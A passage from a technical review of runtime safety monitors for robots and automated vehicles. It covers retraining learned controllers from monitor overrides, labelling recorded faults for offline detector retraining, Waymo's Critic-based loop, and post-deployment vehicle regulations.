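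Checking the plan before the model has finished writing it can save time. In *SafeInferCom* (2026), the model pauses partway and drafts a complete plan on a side branch. A formal verifier labels the draft, and the model then discards the draft and continues with the main plan. The verifier checks the plan against a symbolic description of the task, so it cannot detect errors in that description, in perception or in the robot's movements. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, identifies the main open problem for such methods as the fact that a plan can satisfy its formal specification and still be physically unsafe.

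#### Models that drive or move a robot directly

The evidence is less direct for vision-language-action models, which produce movements instead of a written plan. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four such models on robot manipulation with different safety instructions. In 23.9% of all runs, the robot completed its task but violated the safety requirement, and a general reminder to be safe helped only a little. The models received these instructions in advance, rather than reports of a particular fault, so a more specific message might work better.

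Text can change what a driving model does. *GridDriver* (2026) kept the camera images and the model fixed and altered only the text. Reversing a turn instruction shifted the planned path towards the newly requested side. Some tests also suggested a risk that text could outweigh what the camera shows. A correct fault report might therefore make the model avoid a vehicle it had missed, but a false one might make it brake for a vehicle that isn't there. *Vision and Language* (2026) warns that a planner giving too much weight to words such as "stop" or "wait" may hesitate or freeze when it would be safe to proceed.

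A driving model may also describe one manoeuvre and carry out another. *Commit2Drive* (2026) cites audits in which such models' stated reasoning was often only weakly connected to the path they planned. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitors that compare the two at runtime. If a model receives a report about a parked van and replies that it will change lanes, its new path may still lead into the van. The safety layer therefore has to check the path rather than rely on the reply, as step 4 of the procedure in *Synergistic Simplex* requires.

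## Retraining the learned component while the system runs

A planner that steers around a parked van after receiving a report may still propose driving through the next van, because its parameters have not changed. Online retraining updates the parameters while the system runs. Researchers have mostly tried it on learned controllers, which turn a machine's state into a command, because a monitor can evaluate any command they propose.

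In the original Simplex architecture, an override was final until a person switched the complex controller back on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, made the switch reversible. While the fallback controller is in control, their network keeps proposing commands in shadow mode, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters to make unsafe proposals less likely.

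### How an override becomes a training sample

The network learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward for each action. For an action *a* that would take the machine from state *s* to state *s′*, the retraining reward is:

- a large negative number if *a* is unrecoverable;
- otherwise, a measure of performance, such as progress towards a target.

The monitor already tests whether each action is recoverable, and the result of that test determines the reward. Each training sample consists of the current state *s*, the network's command *a*, the next state *s′* and the reward. When the fallback controller is in control, the machine carries out its command instead of the network's, so the training program simulates one time step to find the *s′* that the network's command would have produced. The samples never include the fallback controller's commands.

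Phan and colleagues' main example is a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 round obstacles. It has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and receives a command every 0.1 s. The monitor uses the stopping-distance check described earlier, with a margin of 0.2 m plus a centimetre for gaps between the distance sensors. At top speed, the nearest obstacle must therefore be at least

0.8²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 m

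away. An unrecoverable action earns −20,000 and reaching the target earns 10,000. Any other action earns −1 − 20*D*, where *D* is the distance to the target in metres.

Suppose the rover is moving at top speed towards an obstacle 0.48 m ahead, the target is 3 m away, and the network proposes to hold its speed. The rover would then be 0.40 m from the obstacle, so the monitor rejects the command. Leaving out the rover's position, heading and other sensor readings, the sample is:

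| Part of the sample | Value |
|---|---|
| State | 0.8 m/s, obstacle at 0.48 m, target at 3 m |
| Proposed action | No acceleration |
| Simulated next state | 0.8 m/s, obstacle at 0.40 m |
| Reward | −20,000 |

Meanwhile, the fallback controller brakes. One step later, the rover is moving at 0.64 m/s, about 0.41 m from the obstacle, and the network proposes a new action from that state. Full acceleration would receive another reward of −20,000, while full braking is recoverable and would receive about −60.

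The training algorithm, DDPG, uses a second network called the critic to estimate the total future reward of an action. The sample lowers the critic's estimate for holding speed near an obstacle, and the algorithm then shifts the controller's parameters towards actions with higher estimates. DDPG can learn from disconnected samples, which is necessary here because proposals made in shadow mode do not form a continuous drive.

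Phan and colleagues also compared ways of collecting samples. Training was more stable when they kept the samples from the network's original training and let new ones gradually replace them. Adding random noise to the proposals made in shadow mode also helped, as did collecting samples all the time instead of only during overrides. They updated the network's parameters only while the fallback controller was in control.

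### When control returns

If the network regained control as soon as it proposed a recoverable action, the two controllers might alternate several times a second. The condition for returning control is therefore stricter than the condition for keeping it. For the rover, the nearest obstacle must be at least

5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.41 = 0.81 m

away. The first term is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed. At that speed the network loses control when the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 m, but it regains control only at 0.81 m. To get there, the fallback controller stops the rover, turns it to a random safe heading and drives on.

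This rule doesn't account for what the network has learned. In their other two examples, Phan and colleagues simulate the retrained network for ten steps and return control to it only if it proposes no unrecoverable actions, so a network that has improved regains control sooner.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, keep the fallback controller in charge for a fixed time. They prove that a measure of the machine's distance from its control goal falls to at most β times its previous value at every step. If β is 0.9 and the measure has to fall from 0.4 to 0.1, 14 steps are enough. On a real four-legged robot, they used ten steps.

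Phan and colleagues write that the choice of return condition does not affect safety. This depends on a requirement they state elsewhere, that the condition must rule out an unrecoverable action in the next step. Their switching rule needs this because it does not test the network's action at the moment control returns. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use the same switching rule with a looser condition. They measure the safety margin with a function *h*, which is positive where the fallback controller is proven safe, and return control if

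h ≥ m × (length of a step) × (current rate of change of h),

taking the rate without its sign, and if the state is far enough inside its normal operating range. They call the condition a heuristic, since the rate can change once the network takes over. As published, the rule could therefore let one bad action through. Testing the network's first action in the usual way would close the gap.

### Results on the rover, the pancreas and the pendulum

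Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points with the monitor switched on. The fallback controller took over in 456 runs and drove for 70,974 steps in total, with one update to the network at each step. They then tested several versions of the network without the monitor, each from the same 1,000 starting points. A run counts as unsafe if the network proposes an unrecoverable action, whether or not the rover collides.

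| Network | Unsafe runs | Timeouts | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After about 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| Initial training extended by 71,000 updates | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| Extended by 1 million | 108 | 78 | 814 |
| Extended by 3 million | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Training for longer did much less good. Phan and colleagues say this is because retraining concentrates on states near the switching boundary, where the network makes its mistakes, while ordinary training starts each run from a random position. Comparing the two by number of updates exaggerates the difference, however, because the program collected a sample at every step of the 10,000 runs, which comes to well over a million samples if those runs were about as long as the test runs. The obstacles also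 stayed in the same places throughout, so the test shows that the network improved on a course it had practised.

Partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, the network's average total reward was lower than at the start, and more runs timed out. A rover that retrained while operating would have been using that version. Every update also creates an untested network, so during online retraining the system's safety depends on the monitor and the fallback controller.

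The second example is an artificial pancreas, which controls the blood sugar of a simulated diabetes patient by delivering insulin. An excessive dose cannot be taken back, so the fallback controller can only switch off the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network to make it unsafe. It was unsafe in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none after a reported 61 updates. Its average total reward rose 2.9-fold. The number of updates is puzzling because the paper also says that the monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs, which would mean at least 250 updates if each step of fallback control produced one.

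In the third example, a motorised cart must keep a pole upright. Retraining reduced the unsafe runs of another undertrained network from 976 to 0 in 1,000. The monitor intervened in only 28 of the 2,000 runs used for retraining, so the first few interventions probably produced most of the improvement. In both of these examples the network started out so poor that it had a lot of room to improve, so the rover is a better guide to what retraining can do for a network that already works fairly well.

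### Whose action to learn from

The fallback controller produces a safe action in every override, so one alternative is to train the network on that action. Phan and colleagues tested this on the pendulum by training new networks for a million steps. In one version, they replaced each unrecoverable proposal in the training data with the fallback controller's action and continued the run. In the other, they kept the network's proposal in the data with a penalty, and the fallback controller ended the run safely.

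When tested without the monitor, the networks trained on replacement actions became unsafe in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 of the 500 steps on average, while the networks trained with penalties became unsafe in none. A second learning algorithm gave the same result, and replacing bad proposals with random recoverable actions worked no better. A likely reason is that replacement leaves the critic with no examples of bad actions, so nothing in the data corrects its estimate for such an action if it is too high.

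However, the two versions also differed in whether the run ended. The reward function listed for the pendulum gives zero for an unrecoverable action and up to 10 for a good step, so most of the "penalty" was the loss of all later rewards. Testing a version that recorded the bad action but let the run continue would show how much each difference mattered.

#### Adding the fallback controller's actions to the penalty

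Damare and colleagues seem to contradict this result. Their network regulates the voltage of a solar installation in a simulated microgrid, a small local power grid. They report comparable benefits from retraining it in shadow mode and retraining it on the fallback controller's actions, and prefer the second method because it needs no simulator. But they always included the network's own action, the one that caused the override, in the data as well, with a reward of −1,000. The fallback controller's actions therefore supplemented the penalty rather than replacing it.

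To provoke overrides, the researchers ran an attack algorithm that makes small changes to the network's input. From 100,000 starting states, it found eight or fewer successful attacks for each of three microgrid layouts. They retrained the network on these attacks one after another, then repeated the attacks. Some still worked with *m* = 2 in the return condition, but none did with *m* = 3 or 4. A larger *m* keeps the fallback controller in charge for longer, which yields more samples. In the first layout, it was in control for 56 steps with *m* = 2, 88 with *m* = 3 and 128 with *m* = 4. Because the test reused the attacks from retraining, it shows that retraining can correct particular mistakes, but not that the network will resist new attacks.

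Retraining on a laptop finished an average of 0.285 milliseconds, less than a tenth of a control step, after the return condition was met. The network therefore either waits briefly or starts with slightly older parameters.

#### Fallback controllers as teachers

Cao and colleagues come closer to pure replacement. They call the fallback controller the teacher and the network the student. The student's command is the sum of a fixed part, computed from a physical model, and a learned part. During an override, the program replaces the learned part in the training record with the teacher's command minus the fixed part. If the teacher commands 6 units and the fixed part is 4, the program records 2 as the learned part.

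Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, store the student's steps and the teacher's steps separately and draw each training batch from both. They measure how far the machine is from the centre of its safe region with a number *V*, which approaches 1 near the edge. In a batch of *L* samples, the number that come from the teacher is

L × (ρ₁V + ρ₂),

rounded up and limited to *L*. With *L* = 5, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, the batch contains three of the teacher's samples when *V* is 0.5, and only the teacher's samples when *V* is 1.

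Two differences from the pendulum test probably explain why learning from a teacher works here.

In both systems, the student gets negative feedback on its own drift well before an override, because much of the reward is the decrease in a measure like *V* from one step to the next. A student's step that raises it from 0.30 to 0.34 earns −0.04, and a teacher's step that lowers it from 0.36 to 0.30 earns 0.06. By contrast, the reward in Phan and colleagues' pendulum test deducts 1 − cos θ for a pole leaning at angle θ. At 10°, with the safety limit at 15°, the deduction is 0.015 out of 10, so a network that never sees a penalised failure gets almost no warning from the angle.

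Overrides also begin earlier in *Real-DRL*, where the teacher takes over at 70% of the safety limits in tests with a pole on a cart. The student can make mistakes within those tighter limits and learn from their actual results. Learning from these mistakes matters because the published pseudocode does not store the step that takes the machine outside the tighter limits, although the paper's text implies that it should. If the code follows the pseudocode, the student never receives a penalty for the action that caused the override.

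The share of training samples that came from the teacher also varied greatly between experiments. For the cart, ρ₁ was 10 and ρ₂ was 0.1, so a batch of 512 came entirely from the teacher once *V* reached 0.09. For a simulated robot, the values were 0.01 and 0.05, so the teacher supplied at most 31 of the 512 samples. That student learned almost entirely from its own actions, so the disagreement with Phan and colleagues is smaller than it looks. In the cart tests, though, adding the teacher's samples made learning faster and more stable than using the student's alone.

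Phan and colleagues avoided the fallback controller's actions partly because a network that imitates a cautious controller may become just as slow. Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, found otherwise with a simulated four-legged robot on rough ground. The teacher alone finished the course in 59.3 seconds and used 29,271 joules. After 4,500 training episodes, the student and teacher together took 45.4 seconds and used 22,278 joules. The student also learned from its own actions, with rewards for speed and low energy use, so its training favored improving on the teacher.

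After 1,500 episodes, an earlier version of the same system hit an obstacle even though the teacher was active. The safety limits covered the robot's speed and body height but not its distance from obstacles, so the student could not learn to avoid obstacles from the teacher's interventions.

### Experiments on a physical robot

Mao and colleagues tested *Real-DRL* on one physical machine, a four-legged Unitree A1 robot walking indoors. The network had first learned in a simulator to make the robot walk at 0.6 m/s. In the physical test, the robot had to walk at 0.35 m/s, keeping its speed within 0.6 m/s of that value and its body height within 12 cm of 24 cm. Each episode lasted 15 seconds.

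*Real-DRL* compares three setups on a real four-legged robot. The robot left the safety limits with a network trained in simulation, and also with a copy that kept learning on the robot without a teacher. It stayed within the limits with the paper's own method, which adds a teacher to the learning network, called the student. The paper also compares the student's behaviour in episodes 1 and 20 with the teacher switched off. By episode 20, after 300 seconds of operation, the student kept the robot safe by itself. Cao and colleagues had reported the same result a year earlier, also with a real four-legged robot and 20 episodes.

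At 30 commands a second, 300 seconds is about 9,000 steps, which is very little for reinforcement learning. The network could already make the robot walk and had a physics-based controller built into its commands, so it only had to adapt to a new speed and a real floor. The evidence is plots and videos, without counts over repeated trials. In further tests with the teacher available, the robot stayed safe when people kicked it, pushed it or dropped a load of about 4 pounds on its back.

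Unlike an ordinary fallback controller, *Real-DRL*'s teacher computes a new control rule from the latest sensor readings each time it takes over. This helps on changing ground but takes time. For the simulated robot, the calculation took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 36 on a small computer made for robots and 150 on a Raspberry Pi. The robot needs a command every 33 milliseconds. The gap between the point where the teacher takes over and the safety limit allows for some delay, but a designer would have to check that it is large enough to cover the calculation time.

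The numerical comparisons come from simulation. On rough, partly icy ground, a robot with *Real-DRL* finished the course in 45.3 seconds, against 55.5 seconds with its teacher alone. A robot with Neural Simplex hit an obstacle. The Neural Simplex robot also had a fallback controller with a fixed physical model, so the comparison does not show that a teacher's actions are better training data than penalties. When Mao and colleagues gave their own teacher a fixed model, it could not keep the robot safe on stony ground either.

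### Whether the network comes to depend on the monitor

A network that trains behind a monitor might learn to rely on it. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected total reward from carrying out action *a* in state *s*, and let *b* be the fallback controller's action. If the monitor silently replaces every unrecoverable proposal with *b*, all such proposals have the same value, *Q*(*s*, *b*), so training does not favor a slight mistake over a severe one. The network may even earn more reward by making mistakes. For example, a rover that drives at full speed until the monitor brakes for it can reach its target sooner than one that slows down by itself.

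A penalty *c* for each override lowers the value of an unrecoverable proposal to *Q*(*s*, *b*) − *c*. Triggering the monitor is no longer worthwhile once *c* exceeds what the network gains by it. Each step reduces the rover's reward by 61 when the target is 3 m away, so saving ten steps is worth about 600, far less than the 20,000 penalty for triggering the monitor. A very large penalty may make the network too cautious. That would fit the rise in the rover's timeouts from 35 to 50 partway through retraining, although the paper does not analyse them.

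The direct way to look for dependence is to remove the monitor and test the network alone.

| Network | Test without the monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, trained on replacement actions | 1,000 runs | All unsafe |
| Pendulum, trained with penalties | 1,000 runs | None unsafe |
| Rover, after retraining | 1,000 runs | 8 unsafe |
| Artificial pancreas, after retraining | 1,000 runs | None unsafe |
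| *Real-DRL* cart, episode 5 | 5 runs of 20 seconds | Stayed within the limits |
| *Real-DRL* robot, episode 20 | One 15-second episode | Stayed safe |

The first row shows that dependence on the monitor can be total. The other rows show that it is avoidable, at least in small control tasks, but they cannot show that the monitor has become unnecessary. A network with no unsafe runs in 1,000 could still have a true unsafe-run rate as high as about 0.3%, and a single 15-second episode provides almost no evidence about rare faults.

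These tests may also miss a subtler form of dependence. A good monitor keeps the machine out of dangerous states, so the network gets little training in them. In shadow mode, the network proposes actions from the states that the fallback controller visits, and the simulator follows each proposal for only one step. A gust of wind or a kick could put the machine in a state that the network has never handled. Mao and colleagues' tests with kicks and pushes do not measure whether the network could recover on its own, because the teacher could intervene.

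The network's dependence on the monitor matters even if designers never intend to remove the monitor, because the monitor's guarantee lapses when a validity constraint fails. A car in fog or a rover on a slippery floor may then have to rely on the network's own competence. During operation, designers can track the share of time the fallback controller is in charge. If that share stays level under unchanged conditions, the network is not learning from its overrides. In *Real-DRL*'s cart tests, the teacher rarely intervened after episode 50.

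### Why perception is harder

These networks are all controllers, and their monitors can evaluate a proposed command as a whole. Phan and colleagues assume that the system's full state is known and that a model can predict the next state. The monitor can also evaluate alternative commands, such as braking instead of holding speed, so the network can find a good action by trial and error without being given the best one.

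A safety layer that compares lists of obstacles provides much less information for retraining a detector. It can report a missed van's position and rough size, but not its class, its speed or the outline of the sides that the laser beams did not reach. If the detector then labels the van a "lorry", the safety layer cannot score that label. Detectors usually train on images in which people have marked every object, but a fault report covers only one object.

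Because the comparison looks only for missed obstacles, a detector could also avoid every penalty by reporting obstacles everywhere. Standing still would be a similarly bad solution for the rover, but its reward rules this out by penalising every step spent away from the target. A detector would also need a counterweight, which might come from mixing reports with fully labelled images from the original training, much as Phan and colleagues kept their rover's old samples.

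If the training program assumes the detector was correct in every image region without a report, it will treat a distant van that both layers missed as empty road, and the detector will learn to ignore vans at that distance. A safer program would learn only from the reported region.

False alarms also do less harm to a controller than to a detector, because the controller only learns to keep farther from obstacles, while the detector learns to report things that aren't there.

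The size of the task is another obstacle. The rover's network takes 36 numbers as input and has about 6,700 parameters, while a detector processes whole images and often has tens of millions. The rover needed about two hours of fallback control in total for its 71,000 updates. An emergency stop from 15 m/s lasts two seconds, so a car that updated its detector only during such stops would need about 3,500 of them to accumulate the same time.

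One advantage of perception is that what the camera recorded at a given moment does not depend on the detector's answer. A training program can therefore run new parameters on the same image at any time, without simulating what would have happened if the answer had been different. Training can wait until the drive is over and a person has added the class and outline that the LiDAR algorithm could not supply.

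## Retraining between missions from recorded faults

Suppose a car's detector misses a sedan parked in the lane ahead at dusk, but the safety layer stops the car in time. In offline retraining, engineers label a recording of that stop after the drive, train a new version of the detector on it together with older data, test that version and release it to the whole fleet.

### Recording and selecting events

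A camera that takes ten uncompressed 1,920 by 1,080 pixel images a second produces about 224 gigabytes an hour, and a self-driving car has several cameras. A practical recorder therefore keeps only the latest few seconds in a buffer and saves them when the monitor reports a fault.

The buffer has to hold camera images from before the sedan comes within the monitor's guaranteed detection range. The detectability model guarantees that the LiDAR algorithm detects the sedan from 21.2 m, but the camera may show it from 100 m. At 15 m/s, the car covers that difference in 5.3 seconds. A buffer of two or three seconds would lose the early images, when detecting the sedan would have left the most time to change lanes. Saving ten seconds before the report and five after it would cover both the approach and the stop.

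To reproduce the fault, engineers need the images, the LiDAR scans, the detector's output and software version, the car's motion, and the fault report with the state of the validity constraints at that moment.

A large fleet will record more events than people can label. Engineers can first merge repeated reports of the same obstacle, then rank what remains. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, propose a drone monitor that predicts the flight path and computes how close it comes to breaking each safety rule. Because this margin is a number, engineers can use it to find near misses as well as violations. They intend the monitor's warnings to guide data collection for redesign or further training, but their position paper reports no retraining results.

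Simpler measures can also rank events. The European Commission presented tests of two such measures on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Each measure's score is the probability that it ranks a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving, where 0.5 is chance. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. Ranking by risk would put non-critical faults at the bottom, so a random sample of them should go to the labellers too.

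### Why a fault report is not a label

The fault report lacks the sedan's class and outline, which the detector needs for training, but later images can supply some of this information. If the detector recognised the sedan from 10 m away, engineers can give the images taken from 100 m the same class label. Because the sedan was stationary, they can also calculate its position in each earlier image from the car's recorded motion. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions automatic labelling programs that categorise the data from flagged events. Such a program can be larger and slower than the software in the car because it has no deadline.

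The report may also be false. Let *p* be the share of scenes in which the detector misses an obstacle, *d* the share of those that the monitor reports, and *f* the share of all other scenes in which the monitor raises a false alarm. The share of reports that are real faults is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a fleet drives through a million scenes. The detector misses an obstacle in one of every 2,000 scenes. The monitor reports 90% of these misses and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 other scenes.

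| | Monitor sends a report | Monitor sends no report |
|---|---|---|
| Detector missed an obstacle | 450 | 50 |
| Detector missed nothing | about 1,000 | about 998,500 |

Only 31% of the reports are real faults, so if a program labelled every report as an obstacle, more than two-thirds of the new labels would be wrong. At one minute per report, a person could check all 1,450 in about 24 hours, so there is little reason to skip this step.

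The 50 obstacles that both layers missed are much harder to find. They are spread over nearly a million scenes without a report, and checking every scene at the same pace would take about 16,600 hours. Engineers need other evidence to find them, such as passenger complaints or collision records.

The reports also become less reliable as the detector improves. If retraining removes four-fifths of the faults, the monitor will send 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones in the next million scenes, so 8% of its reports will be correct. To raise that share to 47%, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to one scene in 10,000.

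Recordings can help show whether a reported obstacle was real. If later laser beams pass through the place where the monitor reported an obstacle, nothing solid is there any more. For a report of a stationary object, that suggests dust or spray, although a reviewer should check that it wasn't a person who then walked away. A rejected report is still useful as an example of a dusty but empty lane and as a test case for the monitor.

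### Forgetting

A network that trains on new examples can get worse at old tasks because it uses the same parameters for both. Suppose the detector reports an obstacle when its score exceeds 0.5, and it gives the sedan at dusk 0.4 and the shadow of a bridge 0.35. Training on the sedan alone might raise the score of every dark, low-contrast shape by 0.2. The detector would then report the sedan at 0.6, but it would also report the shadow at 0.55. Training would not correct the shadow's score because the new data contained no shadows.

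The usual remedy is to mix new examples with old ones, but the right proportion is hard to choose. Suppose engineers add the 450 confirmed faults to a million older images and train in batches of 64. If they draw every batch at random, a new image appears in only about one batch in 35 and may have little effect. If they reserve eight places in each batch for new images, the network processes each new image about 317 times for every pass through the old ones. It may then memorise those images without getting better at similar scenes. Reserving one place reduces this to about 35 times. Engineers have to train with several proportions and compare the results.

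#### An architecture that checks for forgetting

Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, propose an architecture that combines monitoring, adaptation and certification. They work at a US Navy research centre and want to use it for camera software that tracks activity on the decks of ships. Several image classifiers work together, each with two sets of parameters. One set stays fixed for long periods while the other learns from incoming images. The learning set replaces the fixed set only if it meets three conditions:

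- A person approves, unless the designers have switched this requirement off.
- The new parameters meet the safety and performance standards.
- The old parameters fail those standards, or the new ones perform better and the designers have told the system to maximise performance.

A runtime monitor keeps a separate test dataset to check that the classifiers have not forgotten earlier tasks. Depending on the problem, it can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down. A certifier uses simulated future data to predict how long the system will keep meeting its requirements.

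Incoming images have no labels, so the system cannot measure its accuracy on them and relies instead on trust scores, such as the gap between a classifier's two highest softmax values. When the system labels an image confidently, it adds the image to the training data under that label, so it trains on confident mistakes as if they were correct. The experiments use handwritten digits rotated to different angles, which illustrate the danger because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

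The experiments give limited support for retraining between missions. A classifier trained on 80 digits rotated by up to 10° correctly classified all the test digits rotated by 10° to 20°, but only 22% of those rotated by 90° to 120°. In one set of trials, the incoming digits rotated by a further 10° at each step, and retraining made no significant difference. In another, with steps of 5° to 20°, retraining kept accuracy higher, provided the system replaced its old training data quickly. Goodman and colleagues call the change in the first set fast and in the second slow, but the step sizes overlap, so it is hard to tell how much change the system can adapt to.

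The plots show accuracy on the incoming digits but not the original ones, so they do not measure forgetting. Goodman and colleagues leave tests of the certifier to future work. Offline retraining can use their rule that a new version must pass a test of old skills before it replaces the current one.

### Tests before release

A new detector should register the sedan in the recording, but passing that test is weak evidence because the detector trained on those images. Engineers get better evidence by testing it on faults they confirmed and kept out of training. If it misses none of 300 such scenes, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar ones.

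The tests of old skills need a separate result for each kind of object, because an average can hide forgetting. Suppose the tests include 10,000 vehicles and 200 cyclists. If the detector goes from finding 98% of the vehicles to 99%, but from 95% of the cyclists to 85%, the overall share it finds still rises from 97.9% to 98.7%. Engineers also have to count false detections.

Replaying a recording is enough to test the detector by itself, but not the car. A version that brakes earlier would soon be in positions from which the cameras recorded nothing, and the other vehicles in the recording would not react to it. Waymo cites this lack of reaction as a reason for using closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic responds to what the car does.

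Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the last step as a review against twelve acceptance criteria before the company releases safety-relevant software updates. A developer could also run the new detector in shadow mode on some cars first and keep the old version ready in case the new one performs badly.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

Somebody has to decide what happened in each recorded event, and some vehicles already have a person watching remotely. In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) link monitors on board a self-driving delivery vehicle to a remote control centre with a human safety driver.

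The onboard monitor checks two requirements. First, the vehicle must not hit a stationary obstacle. The monitor computes a safe zone around the vehicle's braking path from its speed and steering angle, then checks the LiDAR data for obstacles inside that zone. Second, the vehicle may drive only while its camera images are valid. The monitor measures each image's sharpness and rejects images below a threshold. If either requirement fails, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, and only a safety driver can release the brake.

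The remote driver sees the camera images, the laser points and the safe zone, and chooses how to continue. In the delivery scenario the researchers wrote for their evaluation, the vehicle stops at a narrow stretch of road, and the driver switches it to a slower mode with a smaller safe zone so it can pass. Later it stops because children have run into the street, and the driver waits until they leave. When leaves cover the camera, the driver asks the postman to remove them.

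The original concept includes a database for such events and a second monitor. The first monitor records violations of the safety requirements, and the second records situations that the developers had not tested. Developers then use the records to improve the system. The paper gives two examples, better test cases for the first monitor and better training data for the second, but neither involves retraining the driving software.

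The 2023 version leaves out the second monitor and does not test retraining. After the researchers adjusted the settings, a full-size vehicle on a test track drove towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and stopped at least a metre short. They also had to filter out LiDAR noise that would have caused needless stops, each of which would have entered the database as a violation.

Even a correct record from this monitor does not show that the driving software made a mistake, because the monitor never compares its obstacles with the software's list. At the narrow stretch, the software might have detected the walls and been about to drive safely between them. The remote driver's choice helps show whether the stop was needed, since shrinking the safe zone implies it was unnecessary and waiting implies it was justified. Storing that choice with the recording would help labellers, although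 Aniculaesei and colleagues do not propose it.

### How Waymo uses flagged events

In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company explains how it turns its own driving into training data. The process depends on a learned program called the Critic, which evaluates the driving software, called the Driver:

1. The Critic searches driving logs and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same situations and trains the Driver on it.
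3. The new version drives in simulation, and the Critic checks that the problem is gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version once its safety framework confirms the absence of unreasonable risk.

The 2026 account adds feedback from riders and communities as another way to find problems. It also describes a wider role for the Critic, which checks for uncomfortable braking and rough turns as well as safety problems and traffic violations, so many flagged events may not be safety faults.

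Waymo's training examples show better driving instead of labelled objects. This avoids some of the labelling problem, but someone or something must decide what the better driving was. Waymo does not explain how it checks that decision, beyond the tests in simulation.

The Critic may also miss the Driver's mistakes because Waymo builds the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. Waymo itself writes that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". If the shared model mistakes an overturned trailer for part of the road, the Critic may not flag the Driver's error in step 1 and may approve a version that repeats it in step 3. The Critic has the advantage of working after the event, without a deadline, but a rider's complaint is a more independent check.

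Waymo's cars also carry a separate validation layer, which checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer is the part of the system most like a safety monitor, and its rejections would be an obvious source of training data, but neither account mentions using them for training.

Waymo's figures cover its service as a whole. By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and the 2025 account reports over ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. Better sensors, maps or simulation could explain part of this record. Waymo does not publish how many of the Critic's flags are correct, how much poor driving it misses, or how often a particular fault recurred after retraining. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes the 2025 account as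 an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. The account is good evidence of how the company says it works, but it does not measure what the retraining loop contributes.

### What standards and vehicle rules require after release

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that covers many missed detections, treats field monitoring as part of keeping a function safe after release. The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, deals specifically with AI. Its August 2024 draft has a clause on operation that covers field data collection, risk evaluation, and then retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* describes continuous safety monitoring as mandatory under this clause, but conformity with the document is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

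Binding rules on automated driving are being adopted. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved a package that requires manufacturers to monitor and report real-world performance continuously (UN News, 2026). One part, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs that the rules rely more on a documented safety case, monitoring in service and audits of the manufacturer's safety management than on pass-or-fail tests.

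According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft requires manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences and vehicles to record safety-relevant data. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already provide for reporting in-use data to the authorities that approve vehicles. For driver assistance, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has a section on monitoring the system in operation.

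Under all these regulations, the findings go to the manufacturer and the authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the UN's parallel global regulation, lists monitoring and reporting after deployment but does not mention retraining. A manufacturer that learned its detector was missing parked cars at dusk might lower its vehicles' speed limit at dusk or stop operating them then, instead of retraining the detector. Allowing this choice is sensible, because either measure could take effect long before a new detector was ready. But a manufacturer could presumably comply without ever using a recorded fault to retrain the network that caused it.

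Some proposals from October 2026 address the learned component more directly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands suggested a management system for AI that would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in operation. It would not require a new approval for every model update. Japan raised the problem that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident when the driving system consists of a single network. In that case, the manufacturer could receive a report and its engineers might still have little idea what to retrain.

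Practice also lags behind the rules. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, which describes an EU-funded project on the subject, calls in-use safety assessment "conceptual, not yet operational". The United States is preparing voluntary guidance that may include chapters on data reporting and improvements after deployment. Public comments are open until July 2027.

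### Online and offline retraining compared

| | Online retraining | Offline retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Milliseconds to minutes in the control experiments | Depends on labelling, testing and the release schedule |
| Oversight | The monitor and fallback controller limit the damage from an untested update | People can check labels, and tests can reject a bad version |
| Effect of a false report | Can change the network at once | A reviewer can remove it before training |
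| Effect of a bad update | Usually limited to one machine | Can reach every machine that installs the release |

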